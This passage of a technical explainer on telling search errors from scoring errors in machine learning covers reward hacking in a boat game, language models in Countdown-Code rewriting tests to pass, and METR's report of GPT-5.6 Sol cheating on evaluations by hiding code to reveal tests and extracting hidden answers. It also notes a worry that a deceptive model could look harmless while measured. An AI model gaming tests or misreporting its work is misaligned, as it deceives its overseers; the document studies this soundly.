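If the potential Φ is zero at the end of every run, the total bonus depends only on the starting state, so it can't change which policy is best. With γ = 1, a boat that goes round in a circle loses on the way back whatever bonus it gained on the way out. A fixed bonus for each marker the boat hits doesn't cancel in this way, so it can change which policy is best.

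### A boat that outscored people without finishing the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

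The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its turns to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

When a human player's race is the reference, the comparison test clearly shows a scoring error, because the agent scores higher but behaves worse by the designers' standard. The agent may also have missed the highest possible score, but fixing that would not have made it finish the race. A better learning algorithm might have found a circle that scored even higher.

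### An agent that never finds a reward

Prakash and Buvanesh studied the opposite fault. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a map with ten branches, each ten points long, leading out from a centre. The model had to write out the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. It earned a reward of 1 for the right path and 0 for anything else, so the reward function was exactly correct.

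For each map, the training method drew five answers and subtracted their average reward from each answer's reward. It made answers with a positive difference more likely and answers with a negative difference less likely. But the model never produced a right answer, so every reward and every difference was 0, and the weights did not change. Three other, more elaborate methods, designed to credit useful intermediate steps or encourage varied answers, also failed.

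Under the comparison test, the search is at fault, because a correct path scores 1 and the model's answer scores 0. This conclusion would be wrong if the network could not represent a policy that solves the task. Prakash and Buvanesh ruled that out by adding an equal number of easier maps, with five branches of five points, to the training data. The same model, trained with the same basic algorithm and reward, then learned to solve the hard maps.

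The easier maps helped only if the model learned something from them that it could use on the hard ones. When the easier maps had two branches of five points, the model often explored only two branches of a hard map before answering. When they had five branches of two points, it learned a simple lookup and showed no sign of backtracking on hard maps. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the examples and none of the others. Mixing all three easier kinds with the hard maps worked, so there was no need to know in advance which kind would help.

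An agent can get stuck even if it has some chance of success. If each answer is right with probability p, a group of N answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ,

and only such a group provides a learning signal. With p = 0.01, a group of five does so about 5% of the time. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that it would take 229 answers to have a 90% chance of a signal. With p equal to one in a million, it would take about 2.3 million.

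Fixing this kind of search error can involve temporarily changing the reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model wrote programs and earned a reward only when a program passed every test. On some tasks, none of its attempts did. The researchers first rewarded the share of tests passed, then returned to the original reward. For roughly another 450 training steps, the model passed every test less than 1% of the time, and then it rapidly learned to solve the tasks. The partial reward gave the model a start but was not a full substitute for the original. Keeping it permanently would risk creating a fault like the one in the boat race.

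### A deeper network that fits its training data worse

The same test applies to ordinary training, where the network learns from examples with known answers and the score is how well it fits them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained networks to classify photographs and found that adding layers could make the results worse. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, a 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one.

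Throughout training, the 34-layer network had a higher error on the training images than the smaller network did. It had fitted them less closely, so overfitting does not explain why it also did worse on new images.

The researchers could describe a better set of weights for the 34-layer network without having to find it. If the network copies the layers of the trained 18-layer network and its extra layers pass on their input unchanged, it classifies every image exactly as the smaller network does and has the same training error. These weights serve as the reference in a comparison test. They belong to the candidate space and score higher than the weights that training returned, so training made a search error.

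Training for three times as many steps didn't solve the problem. The researchers checked that the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, had not shrunk to almost nothing in the early layers. They suspected that very deep networks of this type converge extremely slowly, but left the cause for later work.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" made the reference easier to find. If a block of layers should turn an input x into H(x), the layers learned only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and a shortcut connection added x back. Training then only had to drive a block's weights to zero for the block to pass its input on unchanged. The shortcuts added no parameters, and the data and the measure of error stayed the same.

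| Validation error on ImageNet | Without shortcuts | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer network with shortcuts also had a much lower training error than the 18-layer one, which supports the conclusion that optimisation caused the earlier problem.

### Good training results and poor test results

A different fault appeared when the researchers trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset. Its training error was below 0.1%, so a better search could barely have improved the score. But its test error was 7.93%, while a 110-layer network with a similar training error averaged 6.61% over five runs. The 1,202-layer network could have reproduced the 110-layer one, but doing so would have barely changed its training score. By the rule for ties, this is a scoring error. He and colleagues attribute it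 to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million parameters and the dataset was small.

Splitting a trained model's error into three parts separates these cases. Approximation error comes from the limits of the network, estimation error from the limited examples, and optimisation error from training that fails to reach the best fit. The 34-layer network without shortcuts had an optimisation problem, while the 1,202-layer network mainly had an estimation problem. A network that is too small has a large approximation error, which neither better training nor more data can remove.

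A high training error can come from either approximation or optimisation. For the 34-layer network, the copied weights showed that a lower training error was possible, so optimisation was at fault. The 18-layer network had no such reference. Its training error may have been the lowest a network of its size could reach, or training may have missed better weights. A low training error with a high test error usually indicates an estimation problem, if the test data resemble the training data.

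Bottou and Bousquet describe how the usual remedies affect each part.

| Change | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger family of models | Falls | Rises | Varies | Rises |
| More training examples | No change | Falls | Varies | Rises |
| Stopping further from the optimum | No change | No change | Rises | Falls |

The best remedy depends on whether examples or computing time is the limit. If a team has few examples and plenty of computing time, it can make the optimisation error negligible, and the other two errors determine the result. If computing time is the limit, a less exact search can give better results because it leaves time to learn from more examples.

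Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one example at a time, illustrates this. To get ten times closer to the optimum, it needs about ten times as many updates, whereas ordinary gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra ones. But with a million examples, each update of ordinary gradient descent takes about as much computation as a million stochastic ones. Bottou and Bousquet find that stochastic methods give the best results on new data despite being the worst optimisers. Their analysis covers simple models with a single minimum, so it does not prove the same for deep networks, but it shows that removing a search error in training may not be worth the time.

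### Language models that change their own tests

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a language model works on arithmetic puzzles by editing two files. It must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. One file contains the puzzle and a space for the answer, and the other contains the test that checks the answer. The model can earn its reward by solving the puzzle, but also by changing the target or rewriting the test so that everything passes.

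The researchers measured two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if running the test file returns success, even if the file has been altered. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. They trained on the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for evaluation. An attempt counts as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

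An honest solution and a hack earn the same reward if both follow the required format, so the comparison test finds a scoring error whichever model is being trained. But of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles. Their reward had the same fault, but it did no harm because their training never settled on the outputs that exploit it.

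A small change in the starting point could remove this protection. The researchers first trained the models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that earned the proxy reward. About 1.2% of them were hacks. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked without this initial training, hacked on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most probable next token. Llama3.1-8B still hardly ever hacked. When the researchers removed the hacks from the solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78.

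The training algorithm could therefore find honest solutions to most of the puzzles, even with the faulty reward. But the proxy reward did not favor those solutions over hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which the training compares eight answers to each prompt and correct answers earn the same reward as hacks. If three are correct and five are hacks, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the weights.

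Training another copy of the model on the true reward gives a second check on the diagnosis. If that copy succeeds and the original hacks, the optimiser was good enough and the reward was at fault. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) includes this baseline in the same puzzle environment, where training on the proxy reward alone quickly led to hacking. A method that also rewarded resemblance to human demonstrations solved nearly as many puzzles as the baseline, with very little hacking. The paper does not claim that this method will always prevent hacking.

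That paper measures hacking as the average proxy reward minus the average true reward. This difference equals the share of attempts that pass dishonestly minus the share that solve the puzzle but fail the proxy, so it can understate hacking if a model sometimes breaks the test file by accident. Recording both rewards throughout training also gives the score and quality curves used to detect over-optimisation.

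Hacking is easy to identify in the puzzles because anyone can check the arithmetic. It is harder to identify in ordinary programming tasks because, as Khalifa and colleagues point out, a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just contain a bug. For these tasks, they had another language model check for signs of cheating, such as answers copied from the visible tests, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

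### One set of runs and three results

The comparison test requires a team to know which of two policies is better, and this can depend on how the team treats cheating. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

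METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

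| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its runs were the same in all three rows. Counting the attempts in which it cheated as failures may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks if cheating had been impossible. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and would also bias the result if the model cheated mainly on tasks it could not solve.

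METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had the right to review the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The choice of scoring rule would matter to anyone using such results to decide whether a change in training had helped. Transformer describes 11.3 hours as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure from the same runs is more than twenty times higher. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two models' results are comparable only if both models were given the same instructions and scored by the same rule.

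## Diagnosing a system whose score cannot be read

The comparison test and the other procedures described so far all need the score. A team computes it for a reference output, tracks it as the search grows, or replaces it with a better one. None of this is possible with a person or an animal, which may have no explicit score. A trained model can be just as hard to diagnose. Its developers know the training reward, but the network may have learned behavior that earned this reward without representing the reward itself.

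When a system's score cannot be read, an observer has no numbers to compare and must rely on behaviour. Suppose a man who says he is on a diet orders cake whenever the menu offers cake or salad. He may want to eat well and keep failing, which would be a failed search, or he may want cake, which would be a faulty objective.

### One choice and three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair (p, R). The reward R is how much the agent values each action in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward into behaviour. The agent's behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases, so it corresponds to the search, and R corresponds to the score.

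At least three pairs fit the man's behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |
| Orders cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Cake |

If salad is the better meal, the man in the first row has a faulty objective but a perfect search. In the second row he values salad more, but his planner always fails to choose it. In the third he has no objective, so neither diagnosis applies. A friend who wanted to give him what he values would bring cake in the first case, salad in the second, and either one in the third.

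Observing an agent in more situations would not separate its reward from its planning. For any policy, one can define a reward of 1 for the action the agent takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. A planner that takes the most rewarded action then reproduces the policy exactly. A planner that takes the least rewarded action does the same if the reward's sign is reversed, and a fixed rule can reproduce the policy with no reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. If the observer also knew that the agent never made mistakes, behaviour in enough different environments would reveal the reward, apart from harmless changes of scale.

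The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to choose for the man, though not to someone who only wants to predict what he will order. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and a friend brings him cake with probability q and salad otherwise. If the man values cake at 1 and salad at −1, the friend's choices fall short of the best by 2(1 − q) on average. If the values are the other way round, the shortfall is 2q. Whatever q is, one of these is at least 1, half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for any policy a helper adopts, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

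### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. They argue as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward turns any pair that fits into the behaviour itself. The instruction for this is short.
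2. Another short instruction turns the behaviour into any of the three uninformative pairs: the fixed rule with no reward, the reward for doing whatever the agent does, and the reversed version of that reward.
3. If the simplest pair that fits has length K, each uninformative pair therefore has a length of at most K + c, where c is the length of the added instructions.

The uninformative pairs are always among the simplest. Adding two minus signs to the pair that a sensible person would choose produces a pair with the opposite reward, so the two are about equally simple.

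The argument holds only if the programming language can express these instructions briefly. The intended pair could be a single character long in a contrived enough language, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The argument also assumes that every function from rewards to behaviour is a possible planner and that the observer cannot see the agent's inner workings. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not help the intended pair, because the fixed rule runs as fast as the behaviour itself.

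A small c can still matter. If each extra bit of length halves a pair's prior probability, a pair that is 10 bits shorter than its rival is about a thousand times as probable. But when two pairs differ only by a double negation, which one is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest value or the smallest, and that feature of the language is not evidence about what anybody wants.

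To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the intended pair to be clearly more complex than the uninformative ones. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. Their main argument is that the intended pair contains information that the behaviour does not. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The behaviour consists only of the amounts offered, while the intended pair would also have to specify how much of each offer was bias and why the bias seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People disagree about such judgements, and some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an opposing argument.

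This argument is weaker than the rest because a pair can contain more information than the behaviour without needing a longer program. If people compute something like a reward and then plan imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour might do the same, and the intended pair would be as simple as any. But its mirror image would be nearly as simple, so simplicity would still be a weak reason to conclude that the man wants cake.

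### Assumptions about how the agent errs

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The most common one in machine learning is noisy rationality, under which an agent usually takes the better action and makes random mistakes. For two actions,

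P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(cake) − R(salad)))),

where β is positive and measures how reliably the man acts on his values. If he orders cake 73% of the time, β times the difference in reward is about 1. The difference could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1, so his orders do not distinguish a weak preference that he follows carefully from a strong one that he follows carelessly. They do imply that he prefers cake, but only because the model requires β to be positive. With β = −1, the same orders imply that he prefers salad.

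The noisy rationality model misleads when an agent keeps making the same mistake. Under this model, a man who gives in to the dessert trolley every day appears to love dessert. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) instead modelled specific biases and inferred them together with the preferences, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, where a reward of v that arrives in d days feels worth v/(1 + kd). With k = 0.2, £110 tomorrow feels worth about £92, so a person takes £100 today instead. If both payments are 30 days further away, the £110 feels worth about £15.30 and the £100 about £14.30, so the same person waits for the £110. Once the model includes the bias, a single preference for more money explains both choices. But the same choices also fit a person with no bias who particularly values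 having money today.

A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that uncertainty can help in a similar way when people decide between two options. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. At that threshold, the expected harms of treating and not treating are equal, so the doctor regards a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, the doctor would make the same decisions under any trade-off. The paper extends its result to people who decide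 suboptimally, but no such result can cover people who might err in any way at all.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data, which could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But they had to replace an exact planner with an approximate one that a neural network could learn, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain from learning the planner. Their inference method now had its own search problem. Learning a planner also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that work of this kind has assumed that the planner is close to noisy rationality and that the learner can study planners through supervised examples.

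Looking inside an agent can also provide evidence that its behaviour lacks. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob has been playing as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. These motives have exactly opposite rewards but lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, someone reading the code could see which estimate it used and whether it called when the chance of winning was high or low. The reader would still have to trust that a variable called "chance of winning" represented that chance, and the parts of a brain or a neural network have no such labels.

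### More time, easier tasks and higher stakes

An observer who cannot read an agent's score can still test the agent by giving it more time, an easier task or a stronger incentive. These changes should improve its choices if it is a poor searcher, but not if it has the wrong objective.

Suppose the man orders salad rather than cake 40% of the time when the waiter hurries him, and 90% of the time when he has ten minutes to think. If his values are the same in both cases and time only helps him act on them, he prefers salad, and the hurried orders of cake were search errors. These results rule out noisy rationality with a fixed reward, under which he would order his preferred dish more than half the time in both cases.

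Other explanations remain possible. The man's appetite may fade while he thinks, which would change the reward. A rule of ordering cake when hurried and usually salad otherwise fits just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows his behaviour in every situation, hurried or not, so an intervention does not help solve their problem unless the experimenter also assumes what the intervention leaves unchanged.

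| Intervention | Result that suggests a weak search | Assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time | Choices improve | The agent spends the time on the same objective | A search that is stuck does not improve either |
| Easier task | Success on easy tasks, failure on hard ones | The objective is equally sound for both | A faulty objective may match the right one on easy tasks |
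| Higher stakes | Choices improve | The experimenter knows what the agent values | The incentive may not matter to the agent |

An easier task can hide a fault in the score. For example, the score that kept rising with answer length matched people's preferences up to 300 words, so it would have looked sound on tasks with short answers.

Raising the stakes is the test with the most awkward assumption, because it requires knowing what the agent values, which is the thing in question. Doubling the pot gives Alice more reason to be careful whether she wants to win or to lose. Showing her Bob's cards is a better experiment. If she wants money, she will call only when her hand is stronger, and if she wants to lose, only when it is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice such observations would reveal her motive, but only because people make many assumptions when they interpret one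 another. Without those assumptions, we could not rule out that Alice wants money but always chooses the worst action for getting it, in which case she would play exactly like someone who wanted to lose and played well.

### Consistent and variable errors in language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran language models many times on the same task to see whether their errors agreed. They wanted to know whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split the error into two parts:

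error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. The "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, which is the share of the error that varies between runs.

This invented example uses one of their measures, the Brier score, on a question with four options, of which A is correct. The score is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

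| Answers over many runs | Error | Consistent part | Variable part | Variable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| B 90%, A 10% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Each option 25% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The variable share is highest for the model that is nearly always right, and pure guessing gives only 50%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, with at least 30 runs of each. In the science and general-knowledge tests, the runs also differed in the worked examples that came with the question. The main findings were:

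- The variable share rose with the average length of the model's reasoning, or with its number of actions in the software tasks. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.
- When they split the runs on each science question or software task at the median length, the longer half had a much higher variable share but similar accuracy.
- Giving the models a larger reasoning budget on the science questions improved accuracy and slightly reduced the variable share for every model except Sonnet 4.
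- Averaging E answers from o4-mini divided the variance by about E, for E up to 32, and left the bias unchanged.
- In larger Qwen3 models, the variable share fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

If a program passes a software test with probability q, its error is 1 − q, which is the sum of a consistent part, (1 − q)², and a variable part, q(1 − q). The variable share of the error is therefore q, so making a single test harder lowers it. This does not support a commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique by the blogger RobertM, who considered the first finding obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes. When two sets of runs have the same average pass rate, the one with the higher variable share has its failures spread over more tests, rather than concentrated in a few that it always fails.

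The cause of the link with length is less clear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long and plausible chain of reasoning can justify more of the options than a short one can. The link would then come from the questions, not the models. Only the reasoning-budget experiment deliberately gave the models more time, and the variable share mostly fell when it did. This counts against the idea that longer reasoning itself makes answers inconsistent, although Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may also help models correct themselves.

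### Why neither part identifies the fault

Whether the error is consistent or variable is not enough to distinguish a wrong objective from a weak search. In systems with known scores, either fault can produce either kind of error.

| | Search at fault | Score at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong output every run | A beam of width 2 always drops "machine" and returns "I love robots" | Exact search always returns "I love robots", because it has the highest score |
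| Different wrong outputs | Small random pools miss the best answer in different ways | Each large pool contains a different overrated answer |

Variation is not necessarily a fault. Another commenter on RobertM's critique points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a perfect player chooses each move a third of the time.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimisation algorithm moving step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced the consistent error much faster than the variable error. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks' consistent error came from a lack of ability, not a tendency to pursue something else.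 The variable error is open to a similar objection. The networks always chose their most probable next token, so the variation came from the different starting points, not from randomness in the search.

The researchers' analysis weakens the link between consistent error and a wrong objective. They divide bias into how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks. If so, the consistent errors they measured came from models that fell short of a sound training objective, whether because they had learned a different goal or because they lacked the knowledge or skill to meet it.

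RobertM also notes that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever failed. The paper's senior author, Sohl-Dickstein, replies that the measure describes the make-up of the errors, not their number. He still considers such a model safer than one with mostly consistent errors, because its unwanted behaviour would not keep serving the same goal, and he adds that a scheming model would show up as bias. RobertM answers that a deceptive model could appear inconsistent but friendly while someone was measuring it. Repeated runs can't settle that disagreement because they cover only the situations the testers chose.

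*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes interventions to separate the causes of harmful or mistaken actions in long tasks. The tester first repeats the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, it had lost track of the instruction. Next, the tester gives the model a way to ask for more information. If the model then does better, it had failed to seek information. The paper attributes any remaining failures to the model's values.

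Nobody has yet reported results from these tests, and each involves an assumption. The remaining failures could also come from a lack of skill. Repeating an instruction makes it more prominent as well as more recent, so it might also help a model that remembered the instruction but gave it little weight. A tester could check this with a second set of runs that repeats the instruction near the beginning of the task. That would add similar emphasis without bringing the instruction closer to the decision, so the difference between the two sets would measure forgetting better.

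## Choosing which part to repair

Knowing which part of a system is at fault is not enough to decide what to change first, because some repairs take far more work than others, and a score that works well with one search may fail with another.

### Repairs for each finding

| Finding | Repairs to try | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search errors, and higher-scoring outputs are usually better | A wider beam or more candidates, restarts, a different kind of search, a generator that proposes better candidates | Quality rises along with the score |
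| Scoring errors | More data like the failed cases, new features or tests, training on the bad outputs that score too high | A new search with the repaired score does not turn up other overrated outputs |
| No good output in the candidate space | A larger vocabulary, a longer maximum length, a looser format | The search still copes, and the added outputs are not overrated |
| Search errors and scoring errors together | The score first, or both parts at once | The comparison test, repeated after each change |

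The comparison test cannot establish the condition in the first row, but the team can establish it by running a trial with more search effort and recording quality as well as the score.

Training on overrated outputs usually takes several rounds. In the earlier example with five candidates, exact search returned *d*, the worst output. If the team adds *d* to the training data as a bad example and *d*'s score drops far enough, exact search will return *b*, with a quality of 0.8. The team then needs another round to make the score rank *a* above *b*. The system's ordinary search would never have found *d*, so a much heavier search is worth running during development to collect such examples, even if the finished product will use a light one.

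When both parts are faulty, repairing the score first is usually safer, because a stronger search may find outputs that the old score overrates. But the system's output may not improve right away. In the five-candidate example, even a perfect score left the result at *c* until the search improved too. A team that judges the new score only by the system's output might discard it, so the team should also check whether the score ranks known good outputs above known bad ones.

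### When the larger share of errors is the worse target

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 1,000 clips wrong, 700 because of the score and 300 because of the search. The team could collect new recordings to retrain the score, or it could widen the beam. These are its estimates:

| | New recordings | Wider beam |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of this kind | 700 | 300 |
| Errors corrected | 140 | 90 |
| Correct transcripts spoiled | 20 | 10 |
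| Net gain | 120 | 80 |
| Cost in weeks of work | 12 | 1 |
| Net gain per week | 10 | 80 |

The score causes 70% of the errors, but the wider beam gains eight times as much per week of work. The team should widen the beam first and then estimate again. If another week spent doubling the width again would correct 15 errors but spoil 10 transcripts, the net gain would be only 5 per week, and the recordings would become the better choice.

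Running costs can reverse the order. New recordings are a single expense, but a wider beam uses more computing time on every clip. If that extra time costs as much as half a week of work each month, two years of use raise the total cost of the beam from 1 week to 13. Its gain falls to 80/13, or about 6 per week, which is below the figure for the recordings.

A team can base these estimates on small experiments. It can try the wider beam within a day on a sample of clips, but the sample needs to include clips that the recogniser gets right. To estimate the value of more data, it can train on half and then three-quarters of the recordings it already has and see how fast the errors fall. Substituting a perfect version of each part, as in the image-captioning experiment, gives an upper limit on the gain from repairing that part.

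Returns from extra search can diminish quickly. Daumé and Marcu (2005), in *Learning as Search Optimization*, trained a system to divide sentences into phrases. Widening the beam from 1 to 5 raised its F1 score from 93.0 to 94.3 and added a little over an hour to training. Going from a beam of 5 to exact search raised it to 94.4 and added 18 hours.

### A sound score and a good search that fail together

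The comparison of the resources each repair needs treats the two repairs as independent, but the right settings for a score can depend on the search. In *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference*, Kulesza and Pereira (2007) constructed a problem in which the score can produce perfect results and the search has a guarantee, yet no amount of training makes them work together.

The system labels three items. Item 1 can be A or B, item 2 can be B or C, and item 3 can be C or A. Any two items share a possible label, but only one pair can match at a time. The input gives a number for each pair, and the right answer matches the pair with the largest number. An answer's score is the matching pair's number multiplied by the weight the system learns for that pair. If all three weights are 1, the highest-scoring answer is always right.

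The search is a relaxation that also allows an item to take half of each label. If every item does so, every pair half matches. When the numbers are 4, 3 and 3, this mixed answer scores (4 + 3 + 3)/2 = 5, while the right answer scores only 4. The search therefore returns the mixed answer, which is useless because it favours no label. The search's score is never more than 1.5 times the true maximum, which is a fairly good guarantee for an approximate method.

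Suppose the inputs are (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 3, 4). For the right answer to score at least as high as the mixed one every time, the weights must satisfy

4w₁ ≥ 3w₂ + 3w₃, 4w₂ ≥ 3w₁ + 3w₃ and 4w₃ ≥ 3w₁ + 3w₂.

Adding these inequalities gives 4(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ≥ 6(w₁ + w₂ + w₃), which is impossible for positive weights. Replacing the search would help, but more data cannot.

In a second example, suitable weights w₁ and w₂ exist, but training moves away from them. The approximate search is loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring parts of a problem repeatedly exchange estimates. Exact search answers positive or negative according to the sign of α + β, where α and β are two pieces of evidence. The approximate search gives β too much influence and uses the sign of α + 1.089β. In case 1, α = w₁ and β = 0.95w₂, and the answer should be negative. In case 2, α = w₂ and β = 0.95w₁, and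 the answer should be positive.

| Search | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Case 1 | Case 2 | Both right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (−1, 1) | −0.05 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Exact | (1, −1) | 0.05 | −0.05 | No |
| Approximate | (−1, 1) | 0.035 | −0.035 | No |
| Approximate | (1, −1) | −0.035 | 0.035 | Yes |

After each mistake, the perceptron algorithm, a simple training method, moves the weights in the direction that would correct the mistake under exact search. With the approximate search, every pass through the two cases subtracts 0.05 from w₁ and adds 0.05 to w₂. This moves the weights towards values that work with exact search and away from values that work with the approximate search, so the mistakes never stop.

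Kulesza and Pereira also prove that some combinations work. If some set of weights gives the right answers by a margin under the relaxed search, the perceptron finds such weights after a limited number of mistakes. The relaxed search searches exactly over a larger set of answers that includes the mixed ones, so changing the weights has the effect that the perceptron relies on.

Two approximations can compensate for each other. *Learning Convex Inference of Marginals* (2012) describes 2006 work by Wainwright that used the same approximation in training and in the search. According to the paper, the errors partly cancelled, and the approximate search could do better with the resulting weights than with the true ones. Improving only the training of such a system could therefore make it worse.

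### Training the score with the search included

*Reified Context Models* (2015) lists four ways to train a score when exact search is too slow. A team can change the training to account for the search, an approach with a long history in language processing. It can also make the search cover more of the candidate space, use a search that can certify when it has found the maximum, or choose a model simple enough for exact search.

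Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, trained a network by penalising it whenever beam search dropped the correct sentence:

1. Run beam search on a training example.
2. At each step, compare the correct beginning with the lowest-ranked beginning on the beam.
3. If the correct one does not score higher by a fixed margin, record a penalty and restart the beam from the correct beginning.
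4. At the last step, require the correct sentence to outscore the best wrong one by the same margin.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the penalties.

In the earlier recogniser example, a beam of width 2 dropped "machine" because "robots" and "my" were more probable next words. This kind of training would raise the score of "machine" above that of "my" at that step, so the beam could reach "learning". The scores are no longer probabilities, because they are trained to keep the right sentence on the beam.

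One test was to put shuffled words back in order. The table shows BLEU scores on development data for different beam widths in training and in use. Step 2 requires the correct beginning to outscore the last one on the beam, so Wiseman and Rush recommend making the training beam one wider than the beam in use.

| Training | Width 1 in use | Width 5 in use | Width 10 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without search | 26.1 | 30.2 | 31.0 |
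| Beam of 2 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 30.3 |
| Beam of 6 | 28.2 | 34.2 | 34.7 |
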